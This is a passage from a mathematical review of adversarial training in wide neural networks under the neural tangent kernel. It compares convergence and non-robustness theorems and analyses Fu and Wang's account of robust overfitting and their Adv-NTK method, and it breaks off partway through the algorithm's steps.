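The loss on the attacked points, averaged over a training time $t$ from a zero start, is therefore at most $R(g)+\|g\|^2/(2t)$. This bound holds however weak the attack is, but it covers only the attack used in training. If the attack always returned the original input, this would be clean training, and the bound would give no information about robustness. If the attack always reaches a loss within $\eta$ of the true maximum, the average robust loss is at most $R(g)+\|g\|^2/(2t)+\eta$. The random restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran suggest that $\eta$ is often small for PGD.

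Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use a similar argument, borrowed from online learning, for finite networks near their initialisation. They need it because the loss under a heuristic attack may not be continuous in the weights, as a tiny change in the network can move the attack to a different point. Instead of solving the exact problem, Fu and Wang drop the hard limit on the radius and let the attack climb the loss for a fixed time at an adjustable rate, so they can write the search itself as a differential equation. The points it finds need not be the worst in any fixed ball, so their flow is not in general the subgradient flow of $R$. Their linearised version also keeps the kernel functions centred at the clean inputs, so perturbing the inputs does not shift where updates come from.

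When the kernel changes during training, the adversarial flow keeps its form with $K_t$ in place of $K$. With a smooth activation and a unique worst point for each example, the robust loss still decreases, since Danskin's theorem does not require convexity. The distance argument fails because it needs a single RKHS with a fixed norm, and the norm now changes with the kernel. The loss is also no longer convex in the parameters, so the flow can stop at a point that is not a global minimum. The integral formula now combines kernel functions $K_s(x,x_i'(s))$ from different training times $s$, so the learned function need not lie in the RKHS of any one kernel. Fu and Wang prove that the kernel description becomes exact as width goes to infinity. For finite networks, they cite experiments by Loo and colleagues (2022), in which the kernel changed rapidly during adversarial training towards one that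 encodes robust features.

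## Whether a wide network near its initialisation can be made robust

The convexity argument shows that adversarial training with a fixed kernel approaches the lowest robust loss available, but not that this loss is small. For a finite network, this loss depends on how far the weights may move from their random starting values, and the theorems seem to contradict each other. Some show that adversarial training drives the robust training loss almost to zero. Another shows that if the weights stay close enough to their starting values, tiny perturbations change the prediction on at least 90% of inputs, however the network was trained. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from the random function that a network computes before training.

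### The convergence theorem and its premises

The simplest version of the theorem by Gao and colleagues concerns a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

in which only the hidden weights $w_r$ train and the output signs $a_r=\pm1$ stay fixed. The neurons start in identical pairs with opposite signs, so the network outputs zero everywhere at the start. The activation $\sigma$ is smooth, and all inputs and their perturbed copies have unit length. Inputs with different labels must have perturbation sets that do not overlap. The loss must be convex in the output and have a bounded slope, which excludes the squared loss, although Gao and colleagues write that a modified proof can cover it.

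Let $B(R)$ be the set of networks whose weights lie within a total Euclidean distance $R$ of the start. Let $L_A$ be the training loss on the inputs that an attack $A$ produces, and $L_*$ the loss under the worst possible perturbations. If the width is at least of order $R^4/\nu^2$ and the learning rate is of order $\nu$, then with high probability

$$\min_{t\le T}L_A(W_t)\;\le\;\min_{W\in B(R)}L_*(W)+\nu.$$

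The theorem therefore bounds the loss on the training set, under the attack used in training, at the best step of the run. The bound is relative to the robust loss of the best network in $B(R)$. If no network in $B(R)$ is robust, the inequality still holds but gives no useful guarantee.

The attack can be any rule that returns a point in the perturbation set, even one that returns the input unchanged. Since $L_A$ can then jump as the weights change, the proof treats training as online learning, where an opponent picks a new loss function at every step and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice. Let $D_t$ be the distance from the current weights to $W_*$, the best network in $B(R)$. For a learning rate $\alpha$ and a constant $c$, each step satisfies

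$$D_{t+1}^2\le\Big(1+\frac{c\,\alpha}{\sqrt m}\Big)D_t^2+2\alpha\big(L_*(W_*)-L_A(W_t)\big)+O(\alpha^2).$$

The middle term appears because the loss of $W_*$ on the attacked inputs cannot exceed its worst-case loss. The factor in front of $D_t^2$ accounts for the network not being exactly linear in its weights, and it approaches 1 as the width grows. As long as the attacked loss exceeds the target by more than $\nu$, the weights move closer to $W_*$. This cannot continue forever, so at some step the loss must come within $\nu$ of the target. The same inequality keeps the weights near their starting point. They begin within $R$ of $W_*$, so if they moved further than $3R$ from the start, they would be at least $2R$ from $W_*$, which can happen only if the loss had already reached the target.

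Gao and colleagues prove a similar bound for a ReLU network with $H$ layers, but they have to project the weights back into the ball after every step. The width must be at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\nu^7$, which is about $4\times10^{14}$ neurons per layer for three layers, $R=1$ and $\nu=0.1$, ignoring constants.

To show that the right-hand side is small, they assume that for every $\nu$ the RKHS of the tangent kernel contains a function that stays within $\nu$ of the correct label throughout every perturbation set. A wide network can approximate that function by moving each neuron by at most $R/\sqrt m$, where $R$ depends on the data, the perturbation sets and $\nu$, but not on the width. For the squared ReLU activation only, they prove that such a function exists, but the width is then of order $(1/\nu)^{d+1}$ for inputs of dimension $d$. With $\nu=0.1$ and images of 784 pixels, this gives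 a width of order $10^{785}$. Gao and colleagues regard these existence results only as qualitative guidance.

They also prove that fitting data robustly requires extra capacity. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Some classes of networks that can fit any $n$ labelled points have a VC dimension of order $n\log n$, but any class that can fit $n$ separated points robustly has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

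### Polynomial width for separated data

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension. They proved convergence for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with no projection step, assuming a minimum distance between training points. If every two training points are at least $s$ apart, the data are $\gamma$-separable for any $\gamma\le s(s-2\epsilon)$, and the required width is polynomial in $d$ and in $(n/\nu)^{1/\gamma}$.

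The assumption is mild for many datasets. In high dimension, random inputs of the kind they consider are about 1.22 apart, and they estimate that the radii used in practice are at most about 1/20, so $\gamma$ is about 1.4. They also found that very few of 500 sampled CIFAR-10 images were close to any other training image.

Their proof constructs the robust function explicitly. They take a polynomial $q$ that is close to 1 when its argument is near 1 and close to 0 for arguments below a threshold, and set

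$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x).$$

Since the inputs have unit length, $x_i\cdot x$ is near 1 only when $x$ is near $x_i$. Around each training point the sum therefore nearly equals that point's label. A network near its initialisation can represent $f^*$ because $q$ has a low degree. The proof also requires the network to stay close to its linearisation at every input at once. The chance of a large gap at any one input is about $e^{-m^{1/3}}$, which is small enough that a polynomial width rules out a large gap anywhere.

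The width is polynomial but far from practical. For 50,000 training points with $\gamma=1.4$ and $\nu=0.1$, the proof uses a polynomial of degree up to about 300 and bounds its coefficients by around $2^{1800}$. Zhang and colleagues list the exponential dependence on $1/\gamma$ as the main thing to improve.

### One gradient step flips the prediction

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. They study the same one-hidden-layer ReLU architecture, but start the neurons as independent standard normal vectors, without pairing them. They consider all networks in which each neuron has moved at most $C/\sqrt m$ from its start, for a constant $C$ that does not grow with $d$ or $m$. Their result requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. For any fixed unit-length input, with high probability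 over the random start, moving the input by one gradient step of length of order $1/\sqrt d$ changes the sign of the output. This holds for all networks in the neighbourhood at once, regardless of which algorithm chose the weights.

The proof compares three quantities:

- The output $f(x)$ is of order 1. It is of order 1 at the start, and moving the neurons by $C/\sqrt m$ changes it by at most $C$.
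- The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has length at least $\sqrt d/4$. It is of order $\sqrt d$ at the start. Moving the neurons switches only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ ReLU units on or off, which is too few to change the gradient much.
- Within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ from $x$, the gradient changes by much less than $\sqrt d$.

A step of length $s$ against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by nearly $s\sqrt d/4$, so a step whose length is a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt d$ is enough to make the output negative. Before training, the output has variance $1/2$ and the gradient has an expected squared length of $d/2$. For an image with 784 pixels and length 1, the output is typically about 0.7 and the gradient has length about 20, so a step of length about 0.04 changes the output's sign.

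If the sign flips, either the original prediction or the perturbed one is wrong, so the input counts towards the robust error. Suppose the theorem fails at any one input with probability at most $p$. Then on average it fails on at most a fraction $p$ of the data, and by Markov's inequality it fails on more than a tenth of the data with probability at most $10p$. So with probability at least $1-10p$, every network in the neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 0.9, for any distribution of unit-length data.

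The theorem is asymptotic, and at ordinary dimensions no width satisfies its conditions. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on width, $d^{2.4}$, exceeds the upper bound, $e^{d^{0.24}}$, until $d$ reaches about 3 million. The support for the claim at realistic sizes therefore comes from experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, scaling the images down to vary the input dimension $d$ between 25 and 784. The networks had clean test errors below 1%, but the size of the gradient perturbation needed to flip a prediction shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, as predicted. They then trained networks adversarially with PGD and projected each neuron back to within $C/\sqrt m$ of its initial weights. With 1,000 neurons and $C=10$, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation radius exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$.

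### Whether the two results conflict

Wang and colleagues address the apparent conflict by arguing that Gao and colleagues merely assume a robust function exists, and that their own theorem suggests this assumption is false. They add that a small gap to the best nearby network means little if that network is not robust, and that Gao and colleagues bound only the training loss.

The focus on training loss does not explain why the two results differ. The theorem of Wang and colleagues holds for any data distribution on the sphere, including the uniform distribution over a fixed training set. If it applied to the networks of Gao and colleagues, those networks would also have a robust training error of at least 0.9, so their robust training loss could not be small.

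Nor does the distance the neurons move settle the matter, at least on its own. The robust network that Gao and colleagues construct moves each neuron by at most $R/\sqrt m$, so it has the form that Wang and colleagues consider, with $C=R$. But $R$ may grow with the dimension and with the difficulty of the data, whereas $C$ is fixed. The other differences become clearer when all the weights are in the same units, with hidden weights that start as standard normals:

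| | Initial function | Movement of each neuron | Width | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | zero | $R/\sqrt m$, with $R$ set by the data, radius and $\nu$ | at least order $R^4/\nu^2$ | small robust training loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | random, scaled by $m^{-1/3}$ | $R/m^{1/6}$, with $R$ set by $n$, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ | polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\nu)^{1/\gamma}$ | small robust training loss |
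| Wang and colleagues | random, of order 1 | $C/\sqrt m$, with $C$ fixed | $d^{2.4}$ to $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | robust error at least 0.9 |

The activation function cannot explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use ReLU units. Width could explain it for the squared ReLU, since $(1/\nu)^{d+1}$ is far above $e^{d^{0.24}}$, but not for Zhang and colleagues, whose widths are polynomial when $\gamma$ is constant. Separation of the data cannot explain it either, because the theorem of Wang and colleagues allows any data on the sphere, however well separated. The remaining explanation is the size of the initial function relative to what the network learns.

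### The random function under the learned one

Near its start, a network's output is the sum of its random initial function and a learned part. Within a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the initial function can change by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d/2}$ in the harmful direction, and the learned part has to outweigh that change. If each neuron moves at most $C/\sqrt m$ and about half of them are active at any input, the learned part is at most about $C/2$. Robustness at radius $\epsilon$ therefore requires roughly

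$$C\ge\epsilon\sqrt{2d}.$$

This crude estimate is consistent with the experiments of Wang and colleagues. For $C=10$ it rules out robustness beyond about $7/\sqrt d$, and they saw the collapse at $5/\sqrt d$. For $\epsilon=0.2$ and $d=784$ it requires $C$ to be at least 8, and in their experiments robust networks appeared once $C$ passed about 25. They took this transition to suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But at a width of 1,000, a neuron's weights have moved by at most $25/\sqrt m = 0.79$ at the transition. Their initial length is about 28, so this is a small change of at most about 3%.

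Zhang and colleagues meet the condition another way, by choosing output weights that shrink the initial function. Apart from bias terms, their network is the network of Wang and colleagues multiplied by $m^{-1/3}$. At the start, its typical output is of order $m^{-1/3}$ and its input gradient is of order $\sqrt d\,m^{-1/3}$, so both are close to zero once $m$ is much larger than $d^{1.5}$. To fit labels of the same size, the neurons must move $m^{1/3}$ times as far, which gives the $m^{-1/6}$ in the table. That distance still shrinks as the width grows, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the network stays close to its linearisation. A fixed kernel is therefore compatible with robustness on the training set. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the network is not robust because the learned part is too small to outweigh the initial function.

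Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, studied how a network's initial function affects its sensitivity to input changes, in a setting with exact formulas. The inputs are Gaussian, the target and the activation are quadratic, the data are unlimited, and the width is proportional to $d$. They train on clean inputs and measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the input gradient. Without its initial function, the linearised network is no more sensitive than the target. They report that including the initial function leaves the test error unchanged but adds that function's own sensitivity to the network's, so the relative harm is greatest when the target is small.

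These two claims cannot both hold for the same function once the width is at least $d$. The linearised network then fits the target exactly, and two quadratic functions that agree on all Gaussian inputs also have the same gradients. With unlimited data, training would remove the initial function completely. The extra sensitivity occurs when the network keeps its initial function, as it does away from the training inputs when data are finite.

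Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived upper bounds on the sensitivity of deep ReLU networks for several common initialisations. In the lazy regime, their bound first rises with width, then falls and levels off at a constant. The bound grows polynomially with depth under He initialisation (variance $2/m$ in the hidden layers), but shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer under LeCun initialisation (variance $1/m$). Their experiments on handwritten digits showed the same trends.

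The benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation mostly reflects the smaller scale of the output. Each ReLU layer shrinks the signal by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the output falls as fast as the bound, and the perturbation needed to change the output's sign stays about the same size. The smaller initial function helps only once the network has learned to produce outputs of a fixed size. Zhu and colleagues also note that the shrinking signal makes deep networks hard to train.

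Their measure averages over random perturbations, which change the output of a locally linear function by roughly $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the worst attack of the same size, or about 1/28 for images of 784 pixels. They also found that two-layer networks trained outside the lazy regime were less sensitive than lazy ones. But those networks started with tiny weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of feature learning from that of a smaller initial function.

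*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) gives an upper bound on adversarial risk that depends on the norm of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. In that analysis, training for more epochs improves clean performance and reduces the influence of the initial weights, but worsens robustness.

### Starting the network at zero

The mirrored initialisation that Gao and colleagues use makes the initial function zero everywhere. The input gradient is then also zero at initialisation, so the step in Wang and colleagues' proof that shows this gradient is large no longer holds. They describe the choice of initialisation as a potentially unimportant difference between the two papers, but a simple example shows that it matters.

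Take a ReLU network with a mirrored start and a fixed unit vector $v$. Move each neuron by $a_r(c/\sqrt m)\,v$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Two paired neurons with the same initial weights $w$ then contribute, up to the factor $1/\sqrt m$,

$$\sigma(w\cdot x+h)-\sigma(w\cdot x-h),\qquad h=\frac{c}{\sqrt m}\,v\cdot x.$$

Since ReLU never decreases, this difference is either zero or has the same sign as $v\cdot x$. As long as at least one pair is active, the network's prediction is therefore the sign of $v\cdot x$. If the two classes have $v\cdot x\ge1/2$ and $v\cdot x\le-1/2$, no perturbation shorter than $1/2$ can change a prediction, in any dimension, even though each neuron has moved only $c/\sqrt m$. Without pairing at initialisation, the same movement adds about $\tfrac{c}{2}\,v\cdot x$ to a random function whose gradient has length $\sqrt{d/2}$, and the theorem of Wang and colleagues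 applies.

So their theorem does not extend to mirrored starts or refute the assumption of Gao and colleagues. For the ReLU tangent kernels that Hou and colleagues study, that assumption holds whenever the perturbation balls are disjoint. The remaining obstacle is the norm of the robust function. In the linearised network, the weights must move a total distance of at least $B$ to represent a function of RKHS norm $B$. A small norm is enough if a single direction $v$ separates the classes by a wide margin. Classes that differ in fine detail need a much larger norm, and Gao and colleagues note that it can grow exponentially with the dimension.

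Mirroring leaves the limiting tangent kernel unchanged. Setting the output weights to zero also makes the initial function zero, but it changes the kernel. According to *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), such a network has only the kernel of its last layer in the lazy limit, and that kernel has very different properties. That paper centres its networks by subtracting the initial output. Deep in the lazy regime, the weight updates become too small for 32-bit arithmetic to be reliable.

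### Near-optimal robust test error

A small robust training loss does not guarantee robustness on new inputs. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves a robustness guarantee on test data for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained on the logistic loss. The proof does not assume that the data are separated, and it allows noisy labels. It does require an attack that always finds the worst perturbation, and training must stop once the weights have moved too far from their initial values.

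Their network starts from random weights, without pairing, and they multiply its output by a factor $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ shrinks the initial function and allows the weights to move farther, up to a distance of order $R/\rho$, where $R$ measures the complexity of a near-optimal robust function. With $n$ training points, they set $\rho=n^{-1/6}$ and the width to $\sqrt n$. As $n$ grows, the robust logistic loss on test data converges to the lowest value that any function can achieve. The allowed distance grows like $n^{1/6}$, so these networks also leave the neighbourhood in which Wang and colleagues prove that robustness is impossible.

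The lowest achievable loss can still be high, for instance if the perturbation balls of different classes overlap. A near-optimal logistic loss also does not ensure a near-optimal error rate when the network classifies by the sign of its output. Li and Telgarsky give an example with two inputs that an attacker can turn into each other. The best constant prediction has a robust error of 1/2. A function that outputs a tiny positive number at one input and a tiny negative number at the other has almost the best possible logistic loss, but a robust error of 1. They prove that a near-optimal loss does ensure a near-optimal robust error if the classification threshold is chosen well instead of fixed at zero.

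Except when there is no perturbation, their bound on test error gets worse as the width grows, so they keep the width well below the number of training points. They do not know whether this restriction is necessary, and they note that in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, wider networks were more robust.

 Wider networks may simply be better at representing a complicated robust function.

Li and Telgarsky use early stopping to keep the network in the regime where their proof works, and they expect this regime to end well before robust overfitting begins. Their stopping rule requires knowing $R$ in advance. A validation set could replace it, but they leave the proof of that to future work. None of these guarantees covers what happens if training continues. Hou and colleagues contrast Gao and colleagues' result, which holds for a suitable training time, with Fu and Wang's finding that prolonged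 adversarial training eventually makes a wide network less robust.

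## Why the effect of adversarial training can fade with long training

Fu and Wang (ICLR 2024) conclude that adversarial training of a very wide network on the squared loss ends at the same function as clean training, and they attribute the loss of robustness in long training to this. Adversarial examples change how fast the network approaches that function and which functions it passes through on the way, but the robustness they bring fades as the network gets close. In their derivation, they replace the usual attack with a smoother one and let the input dimension go to infinity along with the layer widths. Most of the conclusion depends on the second step.

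### An attack that follows a flow

Fu and Wang use an attack with no fixed radius. At training time $t$ it starts at the clean input $x_i$ and climbs the gradient of the loss for a fixed search time $S$, at a speed set by an attack rate $\eta_i(t)\ge0$ for each example. For the squared loss this gives

$$\frac{dx_{i,s}}{ds}=\eta_i(t)\,\big(f_t(x_{i,s})-y_i\big)\,\nabla f_t(x_{i,s}),\qquad x_{i,0}=x_i.$$

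The network stays fixed while $s$ runs from 0 to $S$. A larger rate $\eta_i$ produces a stronger attack, so the rate controls the attack's strength in place of the radius $\epsilon$.

As the input moves, the error at that input grows at the rate $\eta_i\|\nabla f_t\|^2$ times its current size. The squared gradient length is a diagonal value of a second kernel,

$$\Theta_x(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x'),$$

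which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularization kernel. It is built like the neural tangent kernel $K$, but from gradients with respect to the input. If $\Theta_x$ keeps the same value throughout the search, the error grows exponentially:

$$f_t(x_{i,S})-y_i=e^{\Theta_x(x_i,x_i)\,\eta_i(t)\,S}\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

For example, if the input gradient has length 2 and $\eta_iS=0.1$, the exponent is 0.4 and the attack enlarges any error by 49%.

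Fu and Wang prove that, as the input dimension and then the layer widths go to infinity, both $K$ and $\Theta_x$ stay at their initial values up to any fixed training time, at the clean inputs and along the path of the attack. The limiting $\Theta_x$ starts as the variance of the weights, and each further layer multiplies it by that variance and by the average squared slope of the activation function. A ReLU neuron is active with probability one half at any input, so a ReLU network has the same limiting $\Theta_x(x,x)$ at every input.

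### A clock for each example

The linearised network learns from these enlarged errors, but its kernel functions stay centred at the clean inputs. The vector $r_t$ of errors at the clean inputs therefore obeys

$$\frac{dr_t}{dt}=-K(X,X)\,D(t)\,r_t,\qquad D(t)=\mathrm{diag}\big(e^{\Theta_x(x_i,x_i)\,\eta_i(t)\,S}\big).$$

In clean training $D$ is the identity matrix. Here the attack multiplies the influence of each example by its own factor, and it has no other effect. Fu and Wang give the solution in closed form. Averaged over random starts, it is

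$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,y,\qquad \Xi(t)=\int_0^tD(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

This is the clean formula with the training time $t$ replaced by the diagonal matrix $\Xi(t)$. Each diagonal entry acts as the training time for one example. Without an attack, every diagonal entry equals $t$. Under attack, the entry for example $i$ grows faster by the factor $e^{\Theta_x(x_i,x_i)\eta_iS}$.

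If all the clocks show the same time $\tau$, the network at time $t$ is exactly the network that clean training would have produced at time $\tau$, so adversarial training gives nothing that clean training with a different stopping time would not. Any robustness specific to adversarial training must therefore come from differences between the clocks. In an infinitely wide ReLU network, $\Theta_x(x,x)$ is the same everywhere, so the clocks can differ only if the attack rates $\eta_i$ differ between examples.

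### The two-point example with clocks

In the earlier two-point example, the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the labels are 1 and 0. The table shows the outputs at the two training points for four choices of constant clock speeds.

| Clock speeds ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Outputs at $t=1$ | Outputs at $t=2$ | Highest output at $x_2$ | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 (clean) | 0.585, 0.192 | 0.791, 0.159 | 0.192 | 1, 0 |
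| 4, 4 | 0.931, 0.066 | 0.991, 0.009 | 0.192 | 1, 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.946, 0.269 | 0.979, 0.137 | 0.327 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 4 | 0.543, 0.067 | 0.773, 0.034 | 0.082 | 1, 0 |

When the clocks all run at speed 4, the outputs pass through the same pairs of values as in clean training, but four times as fast. The output at $x_2$ still rises to 0.192 before falling.

Unequal clocks change the path that training takes. When the clock of $x_1$ runs faster, training quickly raises the output there, and the spillover at $x_2$ reaches 0.327. When the clock of $x_2$ runs faster, training corrects the spillover almost as soon as it appears, so it never exceeds 0.082. Predictions at other inputs also depend on the clocks. For the new input whose kernel values with the two points are 0.8 and 0.6, the prediction at $t=1$ is 0.44 with clean training, 0.70 when the clock of $x_1$ is faster and 0.38 when the clock of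 $x_2$ is faster.

All of these differences are temporary. In every row the coefficients tend to $4/3$ and $-2/3$, and the prediction at the new input tends to $2/3$.

### The return to the clean solution

The reason is that the quantity $V_t=r_t^\top K(X,X)^{-1}r_t$ can only shrink. Differentiating it with the flow above gives

$$\frac{dV_t}{dt}=-2\,r_t^\top D(t)\,r_t\le-2\|r_t\|^2,$$

because every clock runs at speed 1 or faster. If $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K(X,X)$, then $\|r_t\|^2\ge\lambda V_t$, so $V_t\le e^{-2\lambda t}V_0$ and all the errors vanish. From a zero start, the learned function is always a weighted sum of the $n$ kernel functions centred at the clean inputs. Only one such sum fits all the labels, and it is the minimum-norm interpolant, where clean training also ends. From a random start, adversarial and clean training likewise share a limit, which includes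 the same remnant of the initial function.

When training starts from the zero function, $V_t$ is the squared RKHS distance between $f_t$ and the minimum-norm interpolant. A stronger attack makes $D(t)$ larger, so from any given function this distance shrinks faster than it would in clean training. In this model, a stronger attack therefore only speeds up the network's approach to the clean solution.

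Fu and Wang call this return "AT degeneration" and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. On their account, the matrix $\Xi(t)$ contains all the robustness that adversarial training adds, and its influence fades once the exponential is close to zero. Early stopping works because it ends training while $\Xi(t)$ still has influence.

The predicted effect matches practice in direction but not in size. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, robust overfitting lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' networks by about eight points, but a network that had returned to the clean solution would have lost nearly all of its robust accuracy. The clean kernel predictors that Fu and Wang test at this radius have robust accuracies between 1.3% and 10.0%. Either real training stops long before the network returns to the clean solution, or it leads to a different solution. Li and Li (2025),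 in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, favour the second explanation, in which training leads a two-layer convolutional network to memorise its training set robustly.

### When the closed formula holds

The argument with $V_t$ uses the differential equation and doesn't depend on the closed formula, which is not correct in general. An equation of the form $dr/dt=-M(t)\,r$ has the solution $e^{-\int M}r_0$ if the matrices $M(t)$ at different times commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. Here $M(t)=K(X,X)D(t)$. When no entry of the kernel matrix is zero, these matrices commute only if the ratio between any two clock speeds stays constant throughout training.

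In their appendix, Fu and Wang divide the training time into short intervals and hold the attack rates fixed on each one. Solving the equation exactly on each interval gives one matrix exponential. They then replace the product of these exponentials with a single exponential of the summed exponents, without stating when this is valid, and let the intervals shrink to zero. The replacement is valid when the clocks keep fixed ratios. Otherwise the exact solution is a time-ordered exponential, which is the limit of the original product with later intervals multiplied on the left and usually has no simpler form.

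The two-point example shows how much the order of the speeds can matter. One clock runs at speed 4 and the other at speed 1 for one unit of time, then they swap speeds for another unit. Both clocks read 5 at the end, so the closed formula gives the same answer whichever clock ran fast first.

| Method | Output at $x_1$ | Output at $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed formula, both clocks at 5 | 0.959 | 0.041 |
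| Exact, $x_1$ fast first and $x_2$ second | 0.903 | 0.018 |
| Exact, $x_2$ fast first and $x_1$ second | 0.971 | 0.154 |

In the last row, the fast period for $x_1$ comes late, so its spillover at $x_2$ has had little time to disappear. The function depends on the order in which the clocks advanced as well as on their values. If the attack rates are constant in time, the ratios are fixed and the formula is exact.

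### Large perturbations

Fu and Wang limit their conclusion to small perturbations. Their proof divides every clock by the fastest one and assumes that the kernel matrix, weighted by these ratios, stays positive definite in the limit. In an appendix, they argue that large perturbations can break this assumption. Some clocks then run so far ahead that the ratios for the others tend to zero, and the weighted matrix becomes singular. They argue that training then converges to a different function than clean training does.

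This exception does not hold within their own model. If one clock runs at speed 1 and another at speed $e^t$, the ratio of the slow clock to the fast one tends to zero, but the slow clock still reads $t$, which goes to infinity. The proof with $V_t$ requires only that every clock runs at speed 1 or faster, so it covers this case too. The linearised network therefore returns to the clean solution however strong the attack is.

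Fu and Wang also remark that a large perturbation could act as strong noise and destroy useful features in the training data. This is a more plausible way for large perturbations to matter, but the linearised equation cannot represent it because its kernel functions stay fixed at the clean inputs.

### Whether the perturbation moves the features

The kernel functions can be evaluated at the clean inputs because the perturbation becomes negligible relative to the input in the limit. Fu and Wang treat the input dimension $d$ as a layer width and send it to infinity before the other widths. An input with $d$ entries of ordinary size has a length of order $\sqrt d$. The attack moves it by a distance that stays bounded as $d$ grows, because they assume that the errors accumulated along the search stay bounded. The perturbation is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$ of the size of the input.

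The first layer divides by $\sqrt d$, so the kernel depends on the inputs through $x\cdot x'/d$. Moving $x'$ by $\delta$ changes this quantity by at most $\|x\|\|\delta\|/d$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and vanishes as $d\to\infty$. Fu and Wang prove the corresponding statement for every layer. They add that the theorem also holds for large perturbations, but these are still bounded while the norm of the input grows with $d$.

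The output still changes by an amount that does not vanish, because the input gradient of the random initial function has a length that stays of order 1 in this scaling, and the attack moves the input directly along it. The same steep random function makes the networks of Wang and colleagues so fragile. The learned part of the function is a weighted sum of kernel functions, and its gradient is only of order $1/\sqrt d$, so in this limit the attack exploits only the initial function.

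With a mirrored start, the initial function is zero everywhere, so $\Theta_x$ is also zero and every clock runs at speed 1. Adversarial training then matches clean training throughout, so there is no effect to fade. Training also cannot flatten the function around the training points in this limit, because $\Theta_x$, the squared slope there, never changes. In the exact flow, the shift in the kernel functions reduces those slopes, but this limit removes that shift.

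Practical attacks scale differently, because an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\epsilon$ may change every pixel. Its Euclidean length then grows like $\epsilon\sqrt d$, in proportion to the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and $\epsilon=8/255$, the attack's length can reach 1.74, about 6% of the length of an image with typical pixel values around 0.5. The functions of a ReLU kernel change roughly with the square root of the perturbation, so a perturbation of that size is far from negligible.

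Fu and Wang's experiments confirm that perturbing an input moves its features in practice. Their infinitely wide predictors, averaged over random initializations, depend on a test input only through its kernel values with the training inputs, so a perturbation can change a prediction only by changing those values. The clean kernel predictor for a three-layer network has a robust accuracy of 2.81% at radius 8/255, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the attack must have changed the kernel values enough to overturn almost all the correct predictions.

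### An attack that weakens as the network learns

The flow-based attack has another property that a fixed radius does not share. In the linearised search, the input moves along the initial gradient, whose length at $x_i$ is $g_i=\|\nabla f_0(x_i)\|$. Over the search time it covers the distance

$$\|\delta_i\|=\frac{|r_i|}{g_i}\Big(e^{g_i^2\eta_iS}-1\Big),$$

which is proportional to the current error. With a bounded attack rate, the perturbation shrinks to nothing as the network fits the label. Robust overfitting happens late in training, when errors are small, and by then this attack has almost stopped. An ordinary PGD attack keeps using the full radius.

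A fixed radius $\epsilon$ can be put back into the linearised model. Solving the formula for the exponential shows that the clock of example $i$ must run at speed $1+\epsilon g_i/|r_i|$. With $\epsilon g_i=0.2$, the speed is 1.4 when the error is 0.5, and 21 when the error is 0.01. Because the speeds now depend on the errors, the closed formula no longer holds, but $V_t$ still decreases and the network still reaches the clean solution, now in finite time. For example, a single training point with $K(x_1,x_1)=1$, an initial error of 1 and $\epsilon g_1=0.2$ fits its label exactly at $t=\ln6\approx1.79$.

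The network therefore returns to the clean solution because the kernel functions are kept at the clean inputs, not because the attack weakens. If these functions move with the perturbations, as in the exact flow, training can converge to a different limit.

### From infinite width to real networks

Fu and Wang prove that a wide enough network follows its linearisation over any fixed training interval $[0,T]$, but the linearised network returns to the clean solution in the limit $t\to\infty$. For a large enough $T$, the linearised network is nearly at the clean solution by time $T$, and a network that is wide enough for that $T$ stays close to the linearised one until then. Under their assumptions, a wide enough network therefore comes near the clean solution at some time, but the proof does not show that a network of a given width stays there. The proof also requires a twice-differentiable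 activation function, while their experiments use ReLU.

Networks of ordinary width follow the theory less closely. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) found that the tangent kernel changes significantly during adversarial training, so $K(X,X)$ in the clock equation does not stay fixed.

### Adv-NTK

If the clocks account for the robustness that adversarial training adds, one could skip the training and choose good clock readings directly. Adv-NTK uses this idea, and Fu and Wang present it as the first adversarial training algorithm for infinitely wide networks.

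1. Split the training images into a large set, which defines the kernel predictor, and a small validation set.
2. Replace the diagonal of $\Xi(t)$ in the closed formula with free parameters, all starting at zero.
3. Take a batch of validation images and attack them with PGD, within a fixed radius, against the current predictor.
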